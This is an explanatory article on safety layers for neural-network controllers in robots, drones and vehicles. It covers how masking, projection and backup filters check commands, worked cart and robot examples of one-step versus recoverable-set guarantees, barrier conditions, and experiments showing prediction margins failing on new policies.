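# What a safety layer guarantees in learned control, and how it fails

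## What a safety layer is and what its check decides

A safety layer is a component between a learned controller and the motors, brakes or rotors it commands. It checks each command before the machine executes it, then passes the command on, corrects it or substitutes another. Engineers add safety layers to robots, drones and road vehicles whose controllers are neural networks, because nobody can yet inspect a large network and predict what it will do in every situation. Control engineers usually call the component a safety filter, and computer scientists call it a shield. People who work on safety-critical systems also call it run time assurance.

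The idea of a safety layer is older than its use with neural networks. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), techniques for verifying new kinds of controller have arrived years to decades after the controllers, and a checker lets engineers use a new controller in the meantime. The first shields for learning controllers appeared in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried them first in computer games and only recently on robots and in automated driving.

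### A robot and a wall

Suppose a small robot is driving straight towards a wall and must not hit it. Its state is the list of quantities that matter for the task: its speed and its distance to a line drawn just short of the wall. Its action is an acceleration between −2 and +2 metres per second squared, chosen every half second. The constraint is that the distance must never fall below zero.

The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In the systems considered here, it is a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for quick deliveries, for example) and adjusts the network to collect more of it. A dynamics model is separate from the policy and predicts the next state from the present state and an action. For the robot, basic physics is enough to make this prediction. At speed v and acceleration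 a, the robot covers 0.5v + 0.125a metres in half a second, and its speed changes by 0.5a.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the line, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the policy asks for an acceleration of +1. The model predicts that half a second later the robot will be 0.875 metres from the line, moving at 2.5 metres per second. That state is in the safe set, the states that violate no stated constraint at this moment. But full braking from that speed takes 1.56 metres, so the robot will cross the line whatever it does next. The state is therefore outside the recoverable set, the safe states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the system safe from then on. In this example, an action counts as unsafe if it takes the robot out of the recoverable set. The robot may hold its speed for one more step, since it would then have 1 metre left and need exactly 1 metre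 to stop, but it may not speed up at all.

### Why the check sits outside the policy

An alternative to a safety layer is to subtract reward for every collision during training. This penalty discourages collisions, but the policy can still take actions that cause them. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone with such a penalty while a second drone tried to ram it. Without a shield, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded drone, but it collided many times during training. The shielded drone never collided and learned in a fraction of the time.

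Even a finished policy carries no promise. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways for a safety reward to go wrong. The designer may overlook a detail that the policy then exploits, or the policy may meet states unlike those of its training. In their own tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, policies without any layer still left the safe states after training had converged. (The quadrotor's reward paid for staying near a target point and had no separate safety penalty, so that result counts against plain training more than against penalties.)

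Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each unsafe event and maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost of a run at or below a budget. This limits only the average cost across runs. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs meets the constraint. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, conclude that such a budget does not make any individual run safe, and that sampling errors in training can push even the average over it. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also distinguish between limiting violations in aggregate and requiring safety in every state. Constrained training is still useful alongside a safety layer, because the layer has fewer unsafe actions to correct.

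An outside check can also be independent of what the policy has learned. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a system in which a learned model ranks candidate actions and a fixed test, written for each type of robot, removes the inadmissible ones. The model cannot readmit a removed action, however badly it ranks. They caution that this establishes only which constraints the system enforces. The test also misses any hazard that is missing from the robot's geometric model.

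The check can also often be simpler than the policy, because it can ignore anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the address a drone is flying to. But the policy and the safeguard need separate hardware too. Gao and colleagues warn that a fault in a shared power supply, memory or position estimate can disable both.

### Ways of intervening

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into masking, replacement and projection, according to what happens to the policy's action. These three classes are still in use. We can compare them using the robot at 2 metres and 2 metres per second, where the policy outputs +1 and the acceptable actions run from −2 to 0.

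In masking, the layer works out which actions are acceptable before the policy chooses, and the policy makes the final choice from those actions only. This suits a machine with a few distinct actions (north, east, south, west), since the layer can test each one. Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own method for them, and it works only where a box with sides parallel to the axes can represent the acceptable actions.

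A replacement layer tests an action after the learned controller proposes it and, if the test fails, executes a different one, which need not be related to the original. The layer may draw the substitute at random from the acceptable range or call a fixed failsafe controller, which here would brake at −2. It needs only one known safe action. But neither kind of substitute takes account of the task, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield simulates several steps ahead, including corrections, and picks the safe action with the highest predicted reward.

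Projection looks for the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one, usually by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The "safety layer" that Gal Dalal and colleagues presented in 2018 works this way. For the robot, the nearest acceptable action is an acceleration of 0, which holds its speed. But half a second later the robot is 1 metre from the line, still moving at 2 metres per second, and full braking is the only acceptable action left. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of acceptable actions, and small numerical errors could leave the optimiser with no solution. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports that in a manipulation task, minimal corrections left considerably more residual hazard than retreating did, with no measurable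 gain in task success, because a small correction can keep the load close to the danger.

Krasowski and colleagues classify switching to a backup controller as a kind of replacement. The backup may keep control for many steps, so the designer also needs a rule for handing control back. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such method, model predictive shielding, decides which controller acts. At each update, the filter simulates the policy for one interval and the backup thereafter. If the simulated run violates no constraint and ends in a set of states where the backup can hold the system indefinitely, the policy acts. Otherwise the backup does. A newer method, gatekeeper, interrupts the policy less because it searches for the longest time the policy could keep control before a switch. A third, the backup control barrier function, derives constraints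 from the backup's simulated path and projects the policy's action onto them, without ever running the backup itself.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on the pendulum and the quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three methods kept the system safe throughout. Replacement earned the highest reward on average, and they advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable set of constraints to project onto. But both tasks are small, and the team could compute the protected set explicitly, which is seldom possible for a robot with many joints or a camera. Gao and colleagues' survey of current robotics describes both modified commands and switched controllers but does not rank them.

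### Four outcomes

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most filters intervene in a binary way, either passing the policy's action unchanged or refusing it. That decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the action would actually have been safe. In the table, a "positive" is an alarm, meaning the filter refuses the action, and "fallback" means whatever the system executes after a refusal, whether a corrected action or a backup controller.

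| | The action is in fact safe | The action is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts it | True negative: the policy's action runs, and rightly | False negative: the policy's action runs, as if there were no layer |
| The check refuses it | False positive: the fallback runs without need | True positive: the fallback runs, and rightly |

The two errors have different consequences. Suppose the layer's model sets the robot's maximum braking at 4 metres per second squared, but a wet floor allows only 2. The check now accepts the request to accelerate, because it predicts that the robot will have 0.875 metres left and need only 0.78 to stop. The robot accelerates, just as it would have with no layer installed. When it brakes fully half a second later, it still crosses the line at about 1.7 metres per second.

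If the model instead underestimates the robot's braking, at 1 metre per second squared, the check rejects even holding the current speed, which was safe, and the fallback takes over. A wheeled robot in an empty corridor loses a little time. In other machines the fallback has dangers of its own, so a false positive can also lead to an accident.

A cautious model can cause false positives, and Kim and colleagues identify another cause in the design of backup-based filters. These filters check whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed from the predicted state. For example, a filter whose backup only brakes will override the policy if the backup would hit an obstacle, even when the policy might have steered round it. Such errors are hard to see on a real machine because the refused action never runs. As Gao and colleagues note, an intervention followed by no accident isn't necessarily a false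 alarm, since the intervention may have prevented the accident.

Papers differ on which outcome they call positive, and the difference reverses the meaning of a reported number. Zhong and colleagues treat a predicted collision as the positive, so their main safety statistic, the false-negative rate, measures missed collisions. Keswani and colleagues treat a step classified as feasible as the positive, so their false positive is an unsafe step that the method accepted. Feng, Sahin and colleagues also treat a prediction of safety as the positive in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026). They train a network to estimate from which states failure is inevitable, with a penalty against "false-positive safety predictions", meaning states that look safe but are not. A low false-positive rate in those two papers therefore means that few unsafe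 cases are classified as safe, whereas under the convention used here it means that few safe actions are refused. Recall is the share of unsafe actions refused under the convention used here, but the share of safe actions accepted under theirs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting "safe actions refused" and "hazards accepted". With any other paper, the reader has to find out whether the error let the policy's action through or stopped it.

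### What the guarantee depends on

Krasowski and colleagues call a safety layer provably safe if it has no false negatives, meaning that its check never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. The proof is by induction. If the system starts in a state that has an acceptable action, and every acceptable action leads to another such state, then the system never has to leave the safe set. On a real machine, this argument can fail at any of five points.

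1. The right set. The check has to protect states in which the system can actually remain, and the constraints behind them have to include the hazard that matters. A robot 0.875 metres from the line at 2.5 metres per second satisfies its constraint and is already lost.
2. An accurate prediction. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, one whose predicted range of next states covers everything the real system may do. The wet floor violates this condition.
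3. Correct sensing. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", Könighofer and colleagues write, but it cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly. Zhong and colleagues exclude sensor blind spots from their guarantee for the same reason. The readings must also be recent enough to describe where the machine is now.
4. An available safe action. One has to exist at every step, beginning with the first, and the layer has to find it before the next command is due.
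5. A working fallback. Zhong and colleagues begin theirs with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. Braking will not serve every machine: a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride, in Gao and colleagues' example, may fall over.

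## Stating the guarantee: safe at the next step or safe from then on

A state can satisfy the constraint even when no action can prevent a later violation, as with the robot near the wall. A layer that checks only whether the next state satisfies the constraint can therefore predict that state perfectly and still let the machine crash.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at the 1-metre mark of its track. The cart is at 0.65 metres and moving at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second squared. Every tenth of a second, the layer predicts where the proposed action would take the cart, and accepts the action if that position is short of the wall. The policy proposes coasting every time.

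| Check | Position now | Predicted position if coasting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 m | 0.75 m | Accepted |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 0.85 m | Accepted |
| 3 | 0.85 m | 0.95 m | Accepted |
| 4 | 0.95 m | 1.05 m | Refused |

The layer rejects the action too late. It predicts that even under full braking, the cart will be past the wall, at 1.045 metres, a tenth of a second later. To stop at the wall, the cart would need brakes ten times as strong.

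The collision was already unavoidable before the first check, because the cart needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and had only 0.35. Full braking at the first check would still have cut the impact speed to 0.55 metres per second. After three accepted checks, full braking cuts it only to 0.95.

### The recoverable set and the fixed margin

The cart's recoverable set follows from its stopping distance. If the brakes slow it by a, it stops from speed v in v/a seconds. Its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. No other action stops it in a shorter distance. A cart at position x can therefore stay short of the wall exactly when

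x + v²/2a ≤ 1.

The safe set is x ≤ 1 at any speed. The recoverable set is the same for a cart at rest, but it shrinks as the cart speeds up. It ends at 0.875 metres when the cart is moving at 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres when the cart is moving at 1 metre per second.

A common shortcut is to keep the one-step check but move the line back by a fixed margin m, so that the layer refuses any action that would take the cart past 1 − m. The cart may still reach that point at speed v, where it has m metres left and needs v²/2a metres to stop. The margin therefore suffices only up to a speed of about √(2am), and only if the layer brakes fully as soon as it refuses. With these brakes, a margin of 0.1 metres protects the cart up to 0.45 metres per second. The cart needs 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second and 2 metres at 2 metres per second. A margin wide enough for the top speed also restricts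 the cart more than necessary at low speed. For example, a 0.5-metre margin keeps a cart moving at 0.1 metres per second half a metre from the wall, although it could stop within 5 millimetres.

Some papers call a state "safe" if it satisfies the constraints, while others also require that the system can keep satisfying them from then on. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides states into unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe ones. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle despite full braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) includes only recoverable states in its "safe set", whereas *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) includes every state that satisfies the constraints. The guarantee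 "every accepted action leads to a safe state" therefore covers all later steps in some papers but only the next step in others.

### The 2018 safety layer

The projection method that gave the safety layer its name checks one step ahead, with a fixed margin. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues designed it in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) to let reinforcement learning run on physical equipment, such as a data centre's cooling system, without any violations, even during training.

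Their method works with safety signals, which are measured quantities that must stay within a limit, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. Write c(s) for the value of a signal in state s, C for its upper limit and u for the action. A small neural network g takes the state and estimates how strongly each component of the action moves the signal. The prediction is then linear in the action:

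c(next) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·u

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Dalal and colleagues trained g before the policy, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and ten hidden neurons were enough.

The projection is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The layer executes the action u that

minimises ½‖u − u_policy‖², subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·u ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i.

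If at most one constraint is active, meaning that only one limit affects the answer, the solution is a short formula. For each signal, the layer computes

λᵢ = max(0, [cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·u_policy − Cᵢ] / [gᵢ(s)·gᵢ(s)])

and then subtracts λᵢgᵢ(s) from the policy's action, for the signal with the largest λ. The numerator is the amount by which the policy's action would overshoot the limit. If no signal would overshoot, every λ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

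For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.88, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 per step. The policy outputs a velocity of 0.5, which would take the ball to 0.93. The overshoot is 0.03, so λ is 0.03/0.01 = 3, and the corrected velocity is 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2. The ball ends the step exactly on the limit.

The formula assumes that a feasible solution exists and that only one constraint is active. Dalal and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for obstacle avoidance, since one obstacle is usually the nearest. Where two walls meet, the designer can treat the smaller of the two distances as a single signal.

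The method also assumes that the effects of an action are short-lived, so that changing one or a few actions can prevent a violation, which isn't true of the cart. The program doesn't limit the strength of an action, so it could prescribe harder braking than the cart is capable of. And the linear model has no term for motion that continues by itself. If u is zero, it predicts that the signal will not change, which is right for a ball whose action is its velocity but wrong for a coasting cart.

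Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball chases a moving target along a line or inside a cube, and the policy sets the ball's velocity. In the other two, a spaceship fires thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or in an arena with four walls. The ball's space and the spaceship's corridor were each 1 unit wide, and the layer's limits were moved in from the walls by 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship. They trained with ten random seeds per task and recorded no violations with the layer on any task. They also tried a penalty for approaching the walls, at six different distances, but a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance. On the spaceship tasks, the learning algorithm succeeded only with the layer.

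These gaps are fixed margins. The ball can change its velocity almost at once, so nearly every safe state is also recoverable. The spaceship has inertia, but its gap was enough for the speeds it reached in those tasks. The layer would not have made a faster spaceship start braking earlier.

Later tests on more complicated robots had mixed results. *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), compared a standard learning algorithm with and without the layer. Each robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazards, and it incurred a cost for entering one. With the layer, the average cost per episode fell on five of the nine robots and rose on the four with legs. It fell from 1.68 to 0.20 on a drone and from 23.9 to 0.48 on a three-jointed arm, but rose from 8.0 to 46.0 on Ant, a four-legged robot. Each figure averages only two training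 runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the layer also raised Ant's cost, from 10.4 to 41.2, in a test with moving hazards.

Zhao and colleagues blame the linear model, which fits the complex dynamics of a legged robot poorly. As evidence, they cite another correction method that uses a non-linear cost estimate and had a cost of only 9.2 on Ant. However, that method also estimates the cost of future steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the linear model from the effect of looking only one step ahead.

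### Computing the recoverable set

A layer that looks further ahead tests whether the next state is in the recoverable set. School physics is enough to work out this set for the cart, but for most machines a computer has to find it, and the standard method is reachability analysis.

Let h(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the constraint, for example the distance to the wall. It is negative if the state violates the constraint. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it always takes the best available action. The recoverable set consists of the states where V is zero or more. V satisfies a recursion:

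V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) }

The smallest margin is either the present one or a later one, and the best action makes the smallest later margin as large as possible. To compute V, the program starts with V = h and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After k rounds, V accounts for k future steps, and the program stops when another round leaves V unchanged.

For a cart moving towards the wall, V is 1 − x − v²/2a. At the first check h was 0.35, which looks comfortable, but V was already −0.15. Full braking would have kept V at −0.15, but one step of coasting lowered it to −0.25. If the cart had started at 0.2 metres, a layer that required V(next) ≥ 0 would have let it coast to 0.5 metres and then braked it to a stop at the wall.

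The number of rounds depends on how long a system in an irrecoverable state can delay the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps from any such state, whatever the system does. For a cart moving at 1 metre per second, the assumption holds with a limit of ten steps, because the cart needs ten to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs twenty, so a designer who relies on such a limit must also limit the speed.

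Real machines also face wind, bumps and other disturbances, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* includes in the recursion. It computes the states from which some allowed sequence of disturbances can force a violation within k steps, no matter how the controller responds. The remaining states form the largest set in which the controller can keep the machine despite those disturbances. The guarantee does not cover gusts stronger than the designer allowed for.

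The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Goodall and Belardinelli point out. If a program divides each variable into 100 values, the cart's two variables give 10,000 states, while the 12 variables of a typical drone model give 10²⁴. Learned approximations can do well on small systems. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned set for a simple vehicle with three state variables covered 98.18% of the largest possible set, measured on a cross-section at 5 metres per second. The missing 1.82% leads only to unnecessary refusals, provided the learned set contains no irrecoverable states. For larger machines there is usually no exact set to compare with.

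Backup-based filters test only whether the backup can bring the system back, so they avoid computing the whole recoverable set. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's cart-pole examples, two runs start within the limits. The backup brings one back, but the other breaks a limit.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) goes further and defines safety as the certified ability to fall back on a trusted recovery behaviour. It objects to the usual method of keeping the robot inside one invariant set (a set that the system never leaves once inside), because filters then steer the robot away from the boundary, where it may perform best. The two views are compatible in principle, because some action leads from every recoverable state to another, so the controller can make the whole recoverable set invariant. The disagreement matters in practice because the invariant sets that engineers can certify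 are often much smaller than the recoverable set. But the paper also notes that models are least reliable near a robot's limits, such as when its tyres are about to lose grip, so the performance gained there depends on the model's weakest predictions.

### Shields computed from a model

If a model has a finite number of states, a program can compute the recoverable set exactly. Könighofer and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then chooses the outcome. They call a state dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it. To find the dangerous states, the program starts a list with the states that violate the constraint. It then adds any state where every available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a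 state on the list.

In their example, a drone flies among buildings on a grid, and the wind may push it diagonally. One cell next to a building is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The next round of the computation adds cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and the round after that adds those at three steps. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and current methods handle billions of states, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables.

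This worst-case view treats rare gusts the same as common ones, and sometimes no action counts as safe. A probabilistic shield instead accepts an action if the system could afterwards keep the probability of a violation within the next few steps below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, with a 5% chance in each cell that wind would displace the drone. Lower thresholds gave fewer violations. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long way round a building. It learned faster and earned more reward with either of the higher thresholds.

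The total risk of a run can exceed the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues describe a task of four steps in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and a cautious action never fails. The designer wants a total failure probability of at most 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the system could be cautious from then on. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails in 34% of runs. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by dividing a total risk budget among the steps, which allows very little risk at each step of a long run.

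### Barrier conditions

A barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use the discrete form:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now), with η above 0 and at most 1

If η is 0.2, one step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin. A margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative while the condition holds.

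Whether this condition improves on a one-step check depends on the choice of h. If h is the distance to the wall and η is 1, the condition is the same check that failed the cart. A smaller η causes a different problem. Suppose η is 0.1 and the cart is at 0.1 metres, moving at 1 metre per second. The condition lets it cover 0.09 of the remaining 0.9 metres in the next step, but it covers 0.095 even under full braking. No action meets the condition, although the cart could stop at 0.6 metres, well short of the wall.

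Now let h be 1 − x − v²/2a, which includes the stopping distance. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so braking meets the condition from every state where h is zero or more. η then determines only how early the layer intervenes. The cart may coast to 0.5 metres with η at 1, but the layer begins to slow it at 0.4 metres with η at 0.5.

Designers seldom have such an exact formula, so they build barriers from simpler parts. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard construction for position limits that also restricts the rate of approach. For the cart, it would keep the speed below γ times the remaining distance, where γ is a constant. The proof assumes actuators of unlimited strength. If γ is 2, a cart moving at 1 metre per second with 0.5 metres left is exactly at this speed limit. To stay within it, the cart would have to brake at 2 metres per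 second squared, twice what its brakes allow.

Kushwaha and Biron combine position and velocity in a similar way, and their filter predicts one step ahead with a learned model. It worked on a simulated robot that circled inside a square, with no unsafe episodes. It failed on a robot running along a corridor, which had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall, because the filter could not plan that sequence. With the filter, 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 67% for the same learning algorithm without a filter and 16% for a learned penalty on violations. The barriers covered every constraint in this task, so the failure was not due to an uncovered constraint.

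Each kind of check therefore supports a different claim, and each claim depends on something the designer supplied.

| What the layer checks | What follows if every action passes | What this is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| The next state satisfies the constraint | No violation at the next step | The one-step model |
| The same, with a fixed margin m | The cart can still stop, up to a speed of about √(2am) | The model, the braking strength and the top speed |
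| V(next) ≥ 0 | Some sequence of actions avoids violations from then on | The model, its action limits and disturbances, and the accuracy of V |
| The barrier condition | h never becomes negative | The model and the choice of h |
| The worst-case shield | No state marked unsafe is ever reached | The states and environment moves in the graph |
| The probabilistic shield | After each action, a low-risk continuation exists | The probabilities, the threshold and the number of steps |

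All six also need an accurate model and an available safe action.

### Constraints the check leaves out

A safety layer protects only the constraints it encodes. Kushwaha and Biron tested a filter on a simulated drone that tracked a figure of eight in three dimensions. The task had limits on position, velocity, angles and rotation rates, but the filter encoded only a minimum altitude. The drone never broke the altitude limit in 250 test episodes, but 12.6% of all steps broke one of the other limits, about as many as without the filter (12.2%). An accurate report would say that the filter kept the drone above its minimum altitude, not that it kept the drone safe.

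Adding constraints to the filter helped only partly. With limits on pitch and yaw, the share of steps with a violation fell to 8.1%, but the drone tracked its path less well. When Kushwaha and Biron tried to add a limit on forward velocity, the drone broke a protected constraint in 21% of episodes. To enforce a limit, a filter must predict the limited quantity well and influence it quickly, and it may not be able to do either for every limit in a specification. Kushwaha and Biron's best solution was to keep the altitude limit in the filter and train the policy with a penalty for violating any of the limits. Violations then fell to 0.0% of steps, but the filter checked only the altitude limit at every step, while training controlled violations of the other limits only on average.

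A filter can also cause trouble in parts of the state that its constraint doesn't cover. Choi and colleagues show this with a system of three variables, x₁, x₂ and x₃, in which the filter must keep x₁ at or above zero. Their controller brings all three to rest without the filter, but with it, x₃ grows without bound while x₁ stays within its limit. The rate of change of x₃ is 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The filter keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at or above zero, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is never negative and cannot bring x₃ down. Once x₃ is positive, it grows faster and faster, whatever the policy does. If the last term is −x₃ instead, x₃ settles by itself and the same filter does no harm.

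They found a similar effect on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of vertical, but the cart drifted away. A controller designed to also stabilise the cart stopped the drift, but only when the barrier's rate constant γ was high enough (10 worked and 2 did not). In a version with a second motor at the pole's joint, adding a stability condition for the cart to the filter's optimisation problem also stopped the drift.

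Choi and colleagues derive general conditions under which the other variables can stay bounded. Roughly, some control signal that respects the barrier must be able to stabilise them, and the barrier must respond quickly enough. For a linear system with one input, those variables must be stable on their own. The conditions assume unlimited actuators and guarantee only that a well-behaved controller exists, not that every policy behind the filter will behave well. On a real track, the drifting cart would eventually reach the end. The designer can add the track's ends to the constraints, but must then compute a smaller recoverable set, from which the controller can keep both the pole up and the cart on the track.

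## Bounding the prediction error

All of these checks rely on a predicted next state, and a real machine rarely ends up exactly there. The residual is the difference between the state that occurred and the state the model predicted. What matters to a safety layer is how far this difference moves the barrier function h, the number that must not fall below zero. Kushwaha and Biron call that shift the projected residual. When h is linear in the model's coordinates,

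h(real next state) = h(predicted next state) + projected residual

Suppose the model predicts that an action will leave h at 0.03, but the projected residual is −0.05. The action passes the check, but the real value of h is −0.02, so the machine violates its constraint. A residual of +0.05 would be harmless, because only errors towards the constraint matter.

To absorb such errors, the layer can add a margin ρ to the barrier condition:

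h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now) + ρ

With a margin of 0.05, the layer would have refused the action above. More generally, if an action meets this condition and the projected residual is no lower than −ρ, then

h(real next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(now) + ρ − ρ = (1 − η)·h(now)

and the right-hand side is zero or more whenever h(now) is.

This one-step guarantee holds only if the residual stays within the margin and the optimiser meets the condition with zero slack. (Slack is a variable that lets the optimiser violate a constraint it cannot satisfy, in exchange for a penalty.) If both hold at every step, h never becomes negative. The identity also assumes that the layer can measure h, but a model built on camera images can only estimate it.

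A residual beyond the margin often does no damage, because most actions exceed the requirement. If the margin is 0.05 and the predicted value is 0.40 above what the condition demands, only a residual below −0.45 breaks the condition. Kushwaha and Biron call a step "near active" if this surplus is smaller than the margin. On their quadrotor tasks, at most 3% of steps were near active. The margin covered at least 92% of the residuals on those steps, so the condition failed on at most 0.1% of all steps. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, was near active on 99% of its steps, because it earns more reward the faster it runs. Its margin covered 95% of the residuals on those steps, but the condition failed on 4.8% of all steps. (A failure here means that h fell faster than the condition allows, and h may still have been above zero.)

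### Margins that failed on trained policies

Kushwaha and Biron tested whether a margin measured on one policy still holds for the policies that reinforcement learning produces. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which computes extra features from the state so that a linear equation can approximate non-linear motion. The features are the original coordinates, a constant and between 64 and 256 functions that each measure how close the state is to some reference state. If z is the whole list and u the action, the model predicts

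z(next) = Az + Bu

and regression on recorded data supplies the matrices A and B. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program, which took less than 0.2 milliseconds per step.

The main tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor in two or three dimensions, and controlling two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. For the quadrotors and the runners, the data came from a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions, which is common practice. The margin was the 95th percentile of the residual's size on held-out data from the same policy.

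Coverage is the share of steps on which the residual stays within the margin. On fresh episodes of the policy that had collected the data, coverage was between 0.94 and 0.96, as intended. On other trained policies it was far lower, falling to 0.03 for the worst quadrotor policy and 0.002 for the worst HalfCheetah policy. These figures overstate the danger because they count errors in both directions, including harmless ones, but they do show that the margin no longer bounded the model's error.

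Coverage fell as a policy's actions moved away from those of the policy that collected the data. The rank correlation between coverage and this distance was −0.90 on one quadrotor task and −0.80 on another. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to the data, in which only about 3% of the variance in the actions was independent of the state, because the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions. Regression therefore could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it.

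For example, suppose a system with one state variable follows the rule x(next) = x + 0.5u, and the policy that collects the data always sets u = −x. Every recorded next state is then 0.5x. The model x(next) = 0.5x, in which the action has no effect, fits the data perfectly. So does x(next) = 1.5x + u, in which the action has twice its real effect. Both models have zero residuals on held-out data from the same policy, so calibration would set the margin to zero. If a new policy then chooses u = 0 at x = 1, the real next state is 1, while the models predict 0.5 and 1.5.

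The three-dimensional quadrotor's model had errors of this kind. Its estimates of how strongly each of the four motors changes the vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last error reverses the sign, so the model predicts that more thrust from that motor pushes the drone down. Coverage near the collecting policy's actions was still close to 0.95.

### Varied data, wider margins and adaptive margins

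Kushwaha and Biron compared several remedies. The most effective was collecting data with much more varied actions, which they did by raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3. The motor errors then shrank to between −25% and +12% on the three-dimensional quadrotor and to −0.1% on the two-dimensional one. The table gives the coverage on trained policies before and after this change.

| Task | Typical policy, little noise | Typical policy, more noise | Worst policy, little noise | Worst policy, more noise |
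|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hold position | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Quadrotor 2D, follow a path | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Quadrotor 3D, hold position | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Quadrotor 3D, follow a path | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The typical quadrotor policy came close to the target of 0.95, and repeating the data collection with two other random seeds gave similar results. The remaining low values for quadrotors came from policies that ran the motors at their limits. The running robots stayed well below the target. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that the model's features cannot represent a foot striking the ground.

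More noise also led the quadrotor's yaw angle to pass 180 degrees in one diverging episode, which made the recorded value jump by almost a full turn. This one transition distorted the whole regression until the researchers changed how the data represented angles.

Recalibrating the margin without refitting the model worked badly. The team kept the poor quadrotor models and measured new margins on the trained policy's own episodes. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. In the worst case, the motors could change the barrier value in one step by only 0.71 times the new margin, so the filter would often have had no action that met its condition. Refitting the model on the trained policy's own data instead gave coverage of 0.96 on held-out episodes.

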